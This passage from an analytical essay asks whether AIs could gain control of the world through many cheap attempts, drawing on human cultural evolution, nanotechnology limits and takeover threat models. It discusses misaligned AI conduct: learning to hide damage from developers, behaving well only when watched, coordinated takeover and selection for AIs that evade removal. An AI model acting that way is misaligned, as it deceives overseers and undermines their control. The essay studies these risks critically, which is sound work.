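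This partly answers a point in AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until they affect large-scale motion, and no amount of intelligence can remove the uncertainties at the scale of atoms. A planner can still succeed if it avoids relying on the chaotic details, but it has to know which details it can ignore, and Alison was wrong about that. The planner also needs an environment that does not respond to its tests. A ramp behaves the same way when someone films it, but people who notice that someone is testing their defences may change them, which makes the measurements out of date.

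### The nanotechnology dispute

The same dispute extends to nanotechnology, a much harder problem. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could quickly develop self-copying molecular machines and so stop depending on people. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* argues that nobody, however intelligent, could design such machines without a long series of experiments. It takes no position on whether they are possible.

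The post compares molecular machines with electronics. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, because people have already studied every chip on it. Nobody has a similar catalogue of parts for molecular machines, so the AI would need good laboratories, prototypes and detailed reports on how the prototypes failed. The author thinks people could delay this step for years if they wanted to, though automated factories and better robots might eventually change that.

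An AI might try to simulate the machines instead, since physicists know the relevant laws. The obstacle is the amount of computing required, as in titotal's example of simulating electrons in crystals. In his exact calculation, each extra electron multiplies the data by 1,000, so a computer with 1,000 times the memory could handle only one more. For the more accurate of his two approximations, the running time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a computer 1,000 times faster could handle about 5.6 times as many. For the rougher one, it grows with the cube, so the same computer could handle ten times as many.

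This means that better approximations matter more than faster computers, and an AI might find better ones. A commenter on the nanobots post points out that researchers can check a fast method against a slower, more accurate one, or against published measurements. The AI would also need detailed simulations only for the basic parts of its design, just as circuit designers study a transistor closely and then treat it as a simple component. These are good reasons to think that simulation could replace many experiments. But an approximation that works for familiar molecules may fail for unfamiliar ones, and only new measurements would reveal this. Physicists often use simulations to narrow thousands of candidate materials down to a few, which they then make and test.

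In a reply to the post, Yudkowsky recalled being told in 2008 that even a superintelligence would be unable to predict how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was nothing like a superintelligence, later did this well for a great many proteins. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a problem is too complicated to compute. However, AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it is better evidence for the power of inherited data than for that of reasoning without data. Another commenter added that AlphaFold 2 still makes many errors on some kinds of structure, and that such errors would accumulate in a long chain of untested predictions.

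The two sides also disagree about running many experiments at once. According to the post, even 10,000 simultaneous attempts would probably not be enough, because the information needed to design them does not exist yet. Suppose a machine has ten unknown properties, each with ten possible values, and works only if the designer gets all ten right. There are ten billion combinations, so 10,000 different guesses have one chance in a million of including the right one. But if the designer can test each property separately, 100 tests are enough, and all 100 can run at the same time. Parallel experiments are therefore very useful when the designer knows what to measure and has the equipment, but much less useful when the parts affect one another or the designer has not thought of the property that matters.

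The commenter who quotes Drexler also objects that the post treats human limits as if they applied to a superintelligence. People make frequent mistakes in long chains of reasoning, so they have to keep checking their conclusions against the world. An AI that made far fewer mistakes could reason further between checks. It could also prepare several designs in case most failed, or make designs that could correct themselves. The commenter compares the sceptics to someone in the 1500s who says that nobody will ever know what the Sun is made of, because nobody can go there and take a sample. Astronomers later found out without a sample, but they still had to make measurements, comparing sunlight with the light from elements that chemists had heated in laboratories.

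Another version of the objection imagines 10,000 excellent engineers with perfect memories who think for a billion years but can run only the experiments available to the AI. Nobody knows what they could design, so it would be rash to assume either success or failure. The commenter who compares sceptics to people in the 1500s would not bet on either side at even odds, but leans towards success if forced to choose. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for detailed engineering studies of how much sooner a large workforce of AIs could deliver technologies like this one, and finds that almost nobody has done any. Until someone does, we can conclude only that good reasoning would reduce the number of experiments by an unknown amount.

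### Reasoning about a first attempt at takeover

Yudkowsky's warnings to AI developers count against the idea that reasoning could replace attempts at takeover. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that developers cannot safely rely on tests of weak AIs to predict what powerful ones will do. It compares this to making a man named Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up, so his good behaviour proves little. The supplement also notes that Newton's theory passed an enormous number of tests but would still fail a crew that relied on it near the speed of light.

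An AI planning a takeover would have a similar problem because it could not rehearse how people would respond. Its theory of human behaviour might fit thousands of wars, strikes and epidemics and still be wrong about the response to an AI's open bid for control. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that engineers with strong theories and reliable tools sometimes succeed the first time, as with some space probes. An AI would need a comparably good theory of how people and institutions react.

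The AI could well know more about the developers opposing it than they know about it, because people have written about their own behaviour for thousands of years but understand very little of what goes on inside a large neural network. It still could not read about decisions the developers had kept secret or not yet made.

The claim about inheritance is the strongest, because copying knowledge removes the need to repeat most of the trials that produced it. The claim about observations holds when the observations are relevant to the question, in which case a better reasoner may need far fewer of them. The claim about planning holds when the planner can test the parts beforehand and leave a margin for what it cannot predict. An AI with all three advantages might need only one full attempt at takeover. For that attempt to be a good bet, the plan would have to work across a wide range of human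 responses, including some that the AI could not observe in advance.

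## The view that an AI would have many cheap attempts

The arguments about failure and reasoning are mostly about a single AI that has to decide when to act. Some people think it is a mistake to focus on one AI. No individual human took control of the planet, and they expect AIs also to gain influence as a population made up of copies, successive models and rival products. Most failures would do that population very little harm.

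AIs could get many low-risk attempts in three ways. Copies and successors could pool what they learn. AIs could gain influence by doing ordinary work while people correct their mistakes. Or competition could spread the AIs that gain the most resources, even if none of them plans to take control.

### Copies and successors as one learner

A thousand copies of a model are not automatically one learner. If each copy does its own task and leaves nothing behind, the result is a thousand first attempts. For the attempts to add up, what worked has to reach later copies through at least one of these channels:

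- shared records, such as notes, logs and code that other copies can read
- training, in which developers use the results of past attempts to adjust the next model
- selection, in which developers or users keep the version that works better, whether or not they know why

An AI attempting a takeover could use lessons learned by earlier AIs that did not share its aim. If a well-behaved AI writes a good guide to negotiation, any later AI can use it. Developers might therefore remove a bad aim every time they find one and still leave a growing stock of knowledge for a later model that develops such an aim.

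*TerraLingua* (2026) tests how much a population of AIs depends on shared records. It places 20 language-model agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where they have to find food. An agent lives for at most 100 steps but can reproduce, and a run lasts up to 3,000 steps. The underlying model never changes, and each agent's private memory holds at most 250 tokens (words or parts of words). However, agents can leave written notes that outlive them and that other agents can read, edit or destroy. The researchers ran each version of the experiment five times.

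In the main version, the longest chain of notes, each building on an earlier one, averaged 175 links. When agents could write notes but not read them, the chains stayed short, which the design almost guaranteed because an agent can't build on a note it can't see. More surprisingly, the populations without readable notes survived longer, for an average of 2,251 steps against 1,671. The researchers suggest that these agents had less to think about. Some notes were clearly useful, such as path markers that helped later agents find food, but there was no evidence that a large body of writing helped the population survive.

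Another version gave the agents plentiful food and a longer memory, and the longest chains averaged only 102 links. *TerraLingua* takes this to mean that the agents rarely built on earlier work. But these populations died out after 419 steps on average, so their chains grew more than twice as fast per step as those in the main version. An AI model labeled which notes had influenced which, and it rated most notes as containing nothing new. The experiment shows that agents with fixed weights can accumulate culture, but it is weak evidence that the culture makes them more capable.

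*GlossoGen* (2026) comes closer to showing a gain in ability. Its language-model agents developed new languages, some of which could be taught to new agents, including weaker ones that could not have constructed a language themselves. Many weaker agents can thus benefit from one strong agent's success without having to repeat it. The researchers conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture, which is a more cautious claim than saying they already have one.

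These agents had learned from human writing, so they began with much of human culture. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) removes this advantage by training populations of neural networks without human language or a central trainer. It treats cultural evolution as requiring separate individuals who can try a behaviour, observe it in others and reproduce it. Even a large number of copies of a model do not meet that condition if they never see one another's work.

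Lessons also have to be passed on without being lost. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) studies chains of agents in which each agent sees only the previous agent's output and a fixed instruction, and people judge the final result. No later agent can recover a detail that an earlier one left out. If each agent has a 95% chance of preserving a detail, the detail has only a 36% chance of lasting through 20 retellings. Copies that can all read the original record avoid this loss.

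Even with perfect records, copies may all make the same mistake. Let c be the chance that they share a flaw that dooms the plan, and let q be each copy's chance of success if they do not. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

(1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)^n)

Suppose c is 90% and q is 10%. A single copy then succeeds 1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success cannot exceed 10%, no matter how many copies try. To do better, the population needs variety. For example, copies could work from different instructions, developers could train successors on different data, or later copies could change the plan after seeing earlier ones fail. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares this with farmers planting several varieties so that one disease cannot destroy the whole crop.

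A varied group of AIs may be good at finding a plan that works but bad at carrying it out if they need to act together, because AIs with different flaws may also want different things. A shared flaw makes a thousand copies worse at exploring, but it could give them all the same reason to turn against people.

### Influence gained through ordinary work

The closing section of *Limits to Learning* explains how a group of AIs could threaten humanity even if a single AI could not. If people let the group run part of the economy independently, it could develop its own culture, in which messages carry meanings that people do not notice. AIs are easy to copy, and *Limits to Learning* predicts that a larger group would advance its culture faster, although anthropologists dispute how much population size affects this in humans. People would gradually lose the ability to manage without the AIs, giving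 the AIs a very strong bargaining position.

The languages in *GlossoGen* make this hidden culture somewhat more plausible, because many of them look inscrutable at first but new agents can still learn them. An AI that monitors the others could presumably learn the language too, which gives people a way to respond.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a fuller account of how ordinary work could lead to a loss of control. His essay *What failure looks like* rejects the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He describes two other processes:

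- Machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which slowly leads them away from what they want. A system rewarded for reducing complaints, for instance, might make it harder to complain.
- Training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, much as economies and ecosystems do. These patterns can come to dominate a system and then cause it to break down suddenly.

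A later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), describes a world in which AIs run factories, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Because few people understand the details, humans increasingly train AIs on results: they let an AI act, measure what happens and reward it if they like the outcome. This gives AIs plenty of low-stakes feedback, while humans pay for the attempts and correct the AIs.

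However, an AI might learn the wrong lesson from the corrections. If it damages a server and its developers give it a low reward, it could learn not to cause damage, or it could learn to make sure nobody finds out. Both policies avoid the low reward, and Christiano says it is unclear which one training would produce. Developers who punish every failure they notice might teach an AI that "if we're going to do something bad, it's got to be bigger".

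He does not expect a steady series of worsening incidents. Small acts of misbehaviour that people detect and punish are mistakes even by a misaligned AI's standards, so he thinks AIs would probably make a few and then stop. Such an AI gets a lot of practice at its job and some information about what people notice, but few attempts at seizing control.

AIs mostly monitor one another in this scenario, so a single rebel would probably lose. If they could take over by acting jointly, each AI would have reason to join only if enough others did. Christiano compares this to a human coup. People can remain in control for a long time because every AI expects the others to obey, until a war or a series of failures changes that expectation. No AI can safely rehearse a joint takeover, and a wrong guess about the others could expose it. He puts the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent and expects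 experiments to give clear evidence of the problem beforehand if it is real.

Well before any revolt, people might be unable to take back the work they had delegated to AIs. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". Together these AIs would be much more powerful than humans, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want people to reverse the delegation.

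Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if AIs never coordinate to seek power. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. For example, wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and governments depend on taxes from workers. If AIs did nearly all the work, institutions could prosper without keeping people well off.

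The process consists of many separate decisions. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AIs decide. As people come to expect automation, they invest less in training for the jobs it threatens, which makes it harder to return to human workers. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food.

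Each replacement of a person by an AI is a cheap experiment. If it fails, the company can hire someone, and if it succeeds, the AI usually stays. The long-term result depends on how often people reverse the successful ones. Suppose AIs take over 5% of the decisions that people still make each year. If people never take any back, AIs will make half of all decisions after about 14 years and 90% after about 45. But if people also take back 5% of the AIs' decisions each year, the AIs' share will level off at a half. In general, if a is the share that people hand over each year and b the share they take back, it levels off at

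a / (a + b)

Kulveit and colleagues in effect predict that b will fall towards zero as people lose money, skills and political influence. That seems possible, but it is the least certain part of their argument, because people who still had most of their influence could decide to protect it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this gradual scenario and one other, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Any long interruption would give people time to take back control of decisions.

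### Selection without a planner

Hendrycks argues that competition could produce AIs that gain power at people's expense even if nobody, human or AI, intends it. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes or sex. AIs differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more than others.

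Hendrycks gives the example of companies that instruct their AIs never to break the law, and less scrupulous companies that tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second group of AIs has more options and may make more money, so other companies copy them. He calls the resulting behaviour selfish, meaning only that it helps an AI spread while harming others. A parasite that takes over an ant's behaviour is selfish in this sense, even though it has no plan.

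The Price equation, which he cites, describes how a trait changes in a population:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z could be how strongly an AI tends to gather resources, and w how many successors it leaves. The bars are averages, and the Δz on the right is the difference in z between an AI and its successors. The first term, the covariance of w and z, is positive if AIs that gather more resources also leave more successors. The second is negative if successors tend to gather fewer resources than their predecessors. Developers can therefore oppose the trend by choosing different AIs to copy, which changes the first term, or by retraining each AI's successors, which changes the second.

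A small advantage in spreading can make a rare kind of AI common. If one AI in a million gathers resources aggressively, and such AIs spread 10% faster than the rest in each generation, they will make up half the population after about 145 generations. But if developers find and delete more than about 9% of the aggressive AIs in each generation, those AIs will become rarer. So the outcome depends heavily on whether developers can recognize the aggressive AIs.

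Hendrycks suggests that AI generations could eventually last only minutes. Evolution could also work better on software than on animals because, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes, AIs could pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design rather than by random mutation. However, selection can favour only differences that have had time to affect the outcome. A developer can test a program in minutes, but it may take a year to find out whether an AI runs a company well. Fast generations would therefore mostly improve performance on quick tests.

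*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* extends the argument to a future that starts well. It assumes AIs are fairly kind at first, strong defences stop any sudden bid for control, and AIs leave the Earth to humans. But digital minds are easy to copy and change, and only one lineage has to be "grabby", meaning it tries to gain as many resources as it can. Its descendants would tend to be grabby too, and would end up owning more than the others. The author tentatively guesses that most biological humans would die out within 10 to 80 years. He accepts that powerful AIs could prevent this if they agreed on safeguards early enough.

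The main objection is that people also select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development with the domestication of animals. Wild animals evolved by competing to survive, while developers, customers and regulators want AIs that are helpful and easy to control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, applies this argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. These agents leave descendants mainly by doing well on programming tests that people chose, so the process is less like free evolution than it looks. He adds that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control.

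Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They are less reassured by domestication. Farmers bred cattle for milk or meat, but developers select AIs for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and different users will select for different things. Any attempt to remove AIs that misses some will also favour the ones best at avoiding removal, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

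Boudry replies that users still act as breeders even when there are many of them. Thousands of people bred dogs with no central plan, and their different preferences produced many kinds of dog. If AIs began to reproduce without supervision, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping the defenders.

He is right that competition alone does not make AIs selfish. But his chess example is weak, because a chess program only chooses moves, while an AI that runs a business has many ways to gain influence. A more serious problem is that people can select only for obedience they can observe, so selection will not remove a disobedient AI that behaves well whenever someone is checking. Domestication should therefore work well for traits that show up in everyday use, and less well for how an AI would behave if it had the chance to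 take control.

### Open conflict and the meaning of takeover

An AI would still not learn from ordinary work how people respond to an open bid for control. Its record at work also depends on help from people who wanted it to succeed. This objection is strongest against an AI that learns from business and then suddenly tries to take control.

The objection is weaker in the world Christiano describes, where AIs would already do police work and fight wars, so conflict would be part of their ordinary work. Even so, fighting for one country against another is different from fighting all the people who had been giving the orders. The objection hardly applies to gradual disempowerment, where there may be no open conflict because people could lose the means to resist before they decided to.

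It is doubtful that gradual disempowerment would be a takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single agent causing a single decisive event. Gradual disempowerment might well be irreversible, but people would have agreed to most of the steps, and the AIs might have no more control over the result than people did. It could happen even if every AI did what its user wanted. It is therefore evidence that humanity could lose control through many small changes, but only weak evidence about how well a misaligned AI with a crude world model would do.

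The gradual process could still make a deliberate takeover easier. If AIs already ran most of the economy, a misaligned group of them would start much closer to a decisive strategic advantage than one AI in a laboratory. The group would need to change less of the world, so it would have fewer chances to be wrong about the world.

### The closest match to human history

Selection without a planner resembles the human case most closely, especially if AIs also share records. Competing AIs could gain control as early humans did, without anyone aiming for it or needing to know how, because successful ways of working would spread and most failures would harm only the AIs or companies responsible.

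Ordinary work gives AIs cheaper attempts than humans ever had, but it is a poorer match for human trial and error. The people who stand to lose control would be paying for the AIs' attempts and correcting their errors, whereas early humans had no comparable help.

Selection among AIs also differs from human history because people currently decide which AIs to copy, retrain or delete, whereas mammoths could not control which humans had children. Another difference, which Boudry mentions, is that humans drove several large animals to extinction when no other species could match their intelligence, while AIs that escaped human control would face other AIs working for people. Both differences would shrink if AIs took over choosing and training their successors.

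## How much humans understood of what worked

Anthropologists disagree about whether humans gained control of the planet mainly by understanding the world or mainly by trying many things and copying what worked. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, people reason about causes, so they can invent a tool and refine it within a lifetime. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, tools improve over many generations, and the people who use them often don't know why they work.

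If the cultural niche hypothesis is closer to the truth, humans are good evidence that a crude world model can be enough to achieve a lot, but only for a learner that gets about as many trials as humans had.

### How copying improves a technique

Cumulative culture can improve a technique in four steps:

1. **Variation.** People make the same thing in slightly different ways, because they make mistakes, run short of materials or try something new.
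2. **Biased copying.** Learners prefer to copy whoever seems most successful. They don't need to know which part of the method made the difference.
3. **Retention.** Enough people learn the better version for it to outlive its inventor, and the next generation starts from there.
4. **Recombination.** Someone joins parts of different techniques, for example by gluing a stone point to a wooden spear.

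The violin may have improved largely in this way. Over several centuries, the holes in the front of violins and their ancestors changed from circles to the modern f-shape, which doubled the power of the air resonance. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, cites research showing that the change happened about as fast as expected if makers copied imperfectly and people kept the louder instruments. The makers may also have experimented on purpose.

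Derex distinguishes this kind of gradual improvement from the discovery of new physical effects that people can use. Early bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so makers built ever larger front wheels to gain speed, until the bicycles became dangerously unstable. No further adjustment of the wheel could solve this, but a chain drive did.

Derex thinks trial and error can handle gradual improvement with little reasoning, and even pigeons manage it. When researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced pigeon in a pair with a beginner, the pairs' routes home became more direct over the generations. New effects are harder to exploit because they often bring no benefit until someone combines them with something else. Bent wood stores energy, for example, but an unfinished bow is useless to a hunter. He puts the chance that someone who knew nothing about bows would build one by luck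 at effectively zero. Accidents can still reveal some new effects, as when people living near fires noticed that heat hardened wood.

### A technique nobody could explain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example of copying without understanding is the processing of manioc, a root crop. Bitter varieties release cyanide, which the Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon remove over several days. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids to stand for two more days before baking them. They cannot explain what each step is for.

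Boiling alone removes manioc's bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it can leave enough poison to damage the nerves and the thyroid over many years. Someone who judged the method by its visible results would therefore drop the later steps, save a lot of work and slowly poison her family. Portuguese traders took the plant to West Africa in the 17th century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and badly prepared manioc still poisons people in Africa.

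Testing which steps matter would have been very slow. With ten steps, there are 1,024 ways to keep or drop them. Even dropping one step at a time would take ten tests, each lasting years, and something else might cause the illness in the meantime.

This is a strong case for copying over reasoning when evidence is poor, but not when it is good, because a chemist who could measure cyanide would find the important steps within days. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes a weakness of copying without understanding. Such copying works while conditions stay the same, but if the usual materials run out or the environment changes, people often need to know why a technique worked before they can adapt it.

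### The wheel experiment

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on whether people can improve a technique without understanding it better. They asked French university students to make a wheel roll faster down one metre of sloping track. Each of the wheel's four spokes carried a weight that could be set in 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Placing the weights near the hub makes the wheel easier to spin, and placing them unevenly can give it a better start.

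The students formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The researchers paid each student partly for their own results and partly for the next person's. After the five tries, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
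|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last try | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
| Approximate time for the metre | 29 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Understanding score, out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved about 70% of the possible improvement. Understanding stayed about the same and was somewhat better than random guessing, which would have scored about 3.3 because each question had three options.

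In another 14 chains, the students also wrote down a theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about how close the weights were to the hub, 17 one about uneven placement, only 6 one that covered both, and 18 an irrelevant one. These chains improved about as fast as the others, and the students' understanding barely rose.

Students who had inherited the theory that the weights should be close to the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than other students on questions about that effect and worse on questions about uneven placement. Students who had inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their knowledge, so the theories probably did harm by narrowing what students tried. The wheel problem had only two effects, and the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out.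 Derex and his colleagues expected that in a problem with many effects, knowing more about one would not make up for overlooking all the others.

The task was also well suited to trial and error. A chain had 25 tries in total, and the best of 25 random arrangements would, on average, beat about 96% of all arrangements, though the chance of finding the best one would be only about 0.1%. Random tries would do much worse on something like a molecular machine, which may work only if many parts are right at once. People facing a problem like that need some way to decide what to try.

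### Replies to the wheel experiment

The students had some idea of what to try. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, praised the experiment but pointed out that imperfect understanding is not the same as none, and that the students had avoided changes that would clearly make the wheel worse. Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part.

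In *The elephant in the room*, the psychologists Osiurak and Reynaud argue that researchers have paid too much attention to social skills such as imitation and teaching, and too little to reasoning about physical objects. Osiurak and others repeated the wheel experiment in Lyon and described it in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. They suspected a flaw in the original test of understanding, because one of its three answers, "no difference", was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer would be right about a third of the time could have lost many points by choosing it. The Lyon team removed that answer, wrote longer tests and added a group of people who had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

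*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The researchers used a paired-wheels test like the original one, but also scored people's written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories. Scores on the paired-wheels test were unrelated to wheel speed or theory scores. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

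This is a fair criticism of the claim that understanding stayed the same, but weaker evidence that understanding caused the improvement. Everyone in Gothenburg except the first person in each chain had read a predecessor's theory, so later people could have written better theories partly by copying. Building good wheels may also have improved people's understanding, rather than the reverse. Högberg and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about prehistory from any of the three versions. Their participants set the weights with sliders on a computer, and some were surprised to discover that the wheel in front of them was real.

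Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. A student who notices that wheels go faster with the weights near the hub may have no idea why. Cecilia Heyes points out in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* that Osiurak's side has struggled to define technical reasoning. One of its suggestions is that learning by association links events people can see, while technical reasoning involves things they can't see, such as forces. Heyes also criticizes the other side for not explaining how observing a behaviour leads people to copy it.

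Someone who has learned only an association between weights and speed may find that it fails on a different wheel or slope, while someone who knows about the forces can work out what will change. All three versions of the experiment tested people on the same wheel they had practised with, so they show little about how well anyone would have adapted.

People may also need more understanding to start a technique than to improve one. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people made baskets, and some people had nobody to learn from. The researchers think that reasoning about causes allowed these people to plan a basket at all. Such reasoning may also help someone who finds a discarded tool work out how its owner made it, at least if the tool is simple.

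### What Hadza bow makers knew

The Hadza of northern Tanzania still hunt with bows, so they are better evidence about early humans than students using a computer. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood, working with Robert Boyd, interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. The researchers asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise, such as whether the arrow would go faster if the bow were harder to pull or if the string sat further from the wood. They then compared the answers with the results of engineering research.

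Hadza bow makers understood some trade-offs but not others, and custom seemed to determine some of their design choices. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and there was no evidence that some makers knew much more than the rest. Yet over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, boys start making them as young as three, and hunters provide most of the meat the Hadza eat.

If decades of making and using bows do not add to a man's causal knowledge, as the result for age suggests, then he must learn very little about why bows work from each one he makes. The Hadza succeeded because their predecessors had made an enormous number of bows and passed on the good designs.

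The interviews may have missed some of what the makers knew, because people can learn things through practice that they can't put into words. The people interviewed had also inherited the bow, and its inventors could have understood it better or worse than their descendants do. Harris thinks both hypotheses are partly right, because the makers understood some important features of their weapons.

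### The number of connected learners

If good designs come from many people's trials, larger groups ought to improve their tools faster. In 2004, Henrich proposed a simple model of this. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better by luck or talent. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is about

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

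A group's skill rises if its number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is how much skill a typical learner loses in copying and β is how much learners differ from one another. If α is eight times β, the group needs about 1,700 learners to avoid losing skill. For a harder technique, with α nine times β, it needs about 4,600. If people found a way to halve the loss in the first case, about 31 learners would be enough.

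In this model, accurate copying can therefore make up for having far fewer people. But if learners hardly differ, they have no one better to copy. Software can be copied almost perfectly, which makes α tiny, but identical copies make β tiny too.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago and left a population of a few thousand. Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and eating most kinds of fish, and when Europeans arrived, they had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. Henrich argued that the population was too small to keep its harder techniques. His critics replied that Tasmanians might have had good reasons to give some of them up, for example because getting other food was a better use of their effort than fishing. They also objected to the assumption that everyone could find and copy the best maker.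 The model shows that isolation could cause such losses, but not that it did in Tasmania.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 by comparing the fishing equipment of ten island societies in Oceania. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula, in Vanuatu. It had 71 kinds of tools, compared with Malekula's 13. But the Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, while Yap, with fewer than 5,000, had 43. Ten societies are too few to settle the matter, and better tools might have allowed larger populations instead of resulting from them. Critics also point to studies of hunter-gatherers in which the risk of running out of food predicts the variety of tools better than population size does.

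Laboratory experiments can separate cause from effect, but their results do not all agree. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews several experiments in which techniques improved more in larger groups, or in groups whose members were only partly connected. Partial connection can help because each subgroup works on its own idea for a while before learning about the others. But Nicolas Fay and colleagues reported in 2019 that paper planes flew further over the generations when people could study one predecessor's plane, but not when they could study two or four. They suggested that the extra planes were too much for people to keep in mind.

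So the number of learners probably matters, but mainly when each learner can recognize and use what the others have found. Derex adds that a growing stock of knowledge takes longer to learn, which leaves less time for improving it. People cope by specializing. For instance, the average number of people working on a Hollywood film rose from about eight in the 1910s to about 604 in the 2000s.

### Learning that outlasts the learner

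In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) roughly estimates how much humans gained by passing on knowledge. He is arguing against the idea that human history shows AIs will suddenly become far more capable.

In his account, an animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned disappears when it dies. Only its genes carry information to the next generation, and they change very slowly. Humans pass on part of what they learn. Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments per second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. If one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, then for every genetic adjustment, culture makes about

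2 × 630,000,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 126,000

Pope rounds this to 100,000. He concludes that human abilities grew rapidly because learning began to accumulate, not because brains suddenly became much better. He argues that AI training has no similar waste to remove, because developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training and deleting millions of small ones.

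The estimate depends almost entirely on a guess about how much people pass on. If only one adjustment in a billion produced something lasting, cultural evolution would be about as fast as genetic evolution. Pope also exaggerates the contrast with other animals, since young chimpanzees learn from older ones how to crack nuts. The change in humans may have begun with something more specific, such as language, that let them pass on far more.

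But Pope's main point is plausible, and it fits the evidence from the Hadza. People can learn very little from each trial and still make rapid progress if they keep the results. Pope does not rule out rapid improvement in AI by other routes, such as AIs that contribute to AI research and AIs that look for training data on skills they lack. He expects people to be able to experiment with both along the way.

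### Who paid for the failures

Most human trials carried little risk. A hunter whose new bow shot badly could go back to the old one, and he could usually borrow food. Others were dangerous, such as eating an unfamiliar plant or moving into an unfamiliar country. Explorers sometimes died in places where local people lived well.

The species survived these deaths because people lived in many separate groups. Suppose there are 100 groups, and each has an independent 20% chance of dying out over some period. About 20 groups will die out, but the chance that all 100 do is less than one in a trillion trillion. The survivors can then move into the empty land. The main threat to the species is something that strikes every group at once, such as a change in the climate, because having more groups protects much less against that.

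Fatal failures could improve human techniques even if nobody learned anything from them. If a group with a bad method died out and its neighbours with a better one survived, the better method became more common. The people who died gained nothing from this, and those who benefited were often not their descendants. An agent that cares about its own future would not willingly die so that others could have better methods, but one that cares only about some result in the world might, if other agents with the same aim would carry on.

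Neanderthals also made tools and used fire, but they died out, as did several other kinds of human. Our own survival therefore does not show that the trials were safe for the species. We know the history of the one kind that survived, so we are likely to underestimate how often this sort of trial and error ends in extinction.

### A learner with few trials and better reasoning

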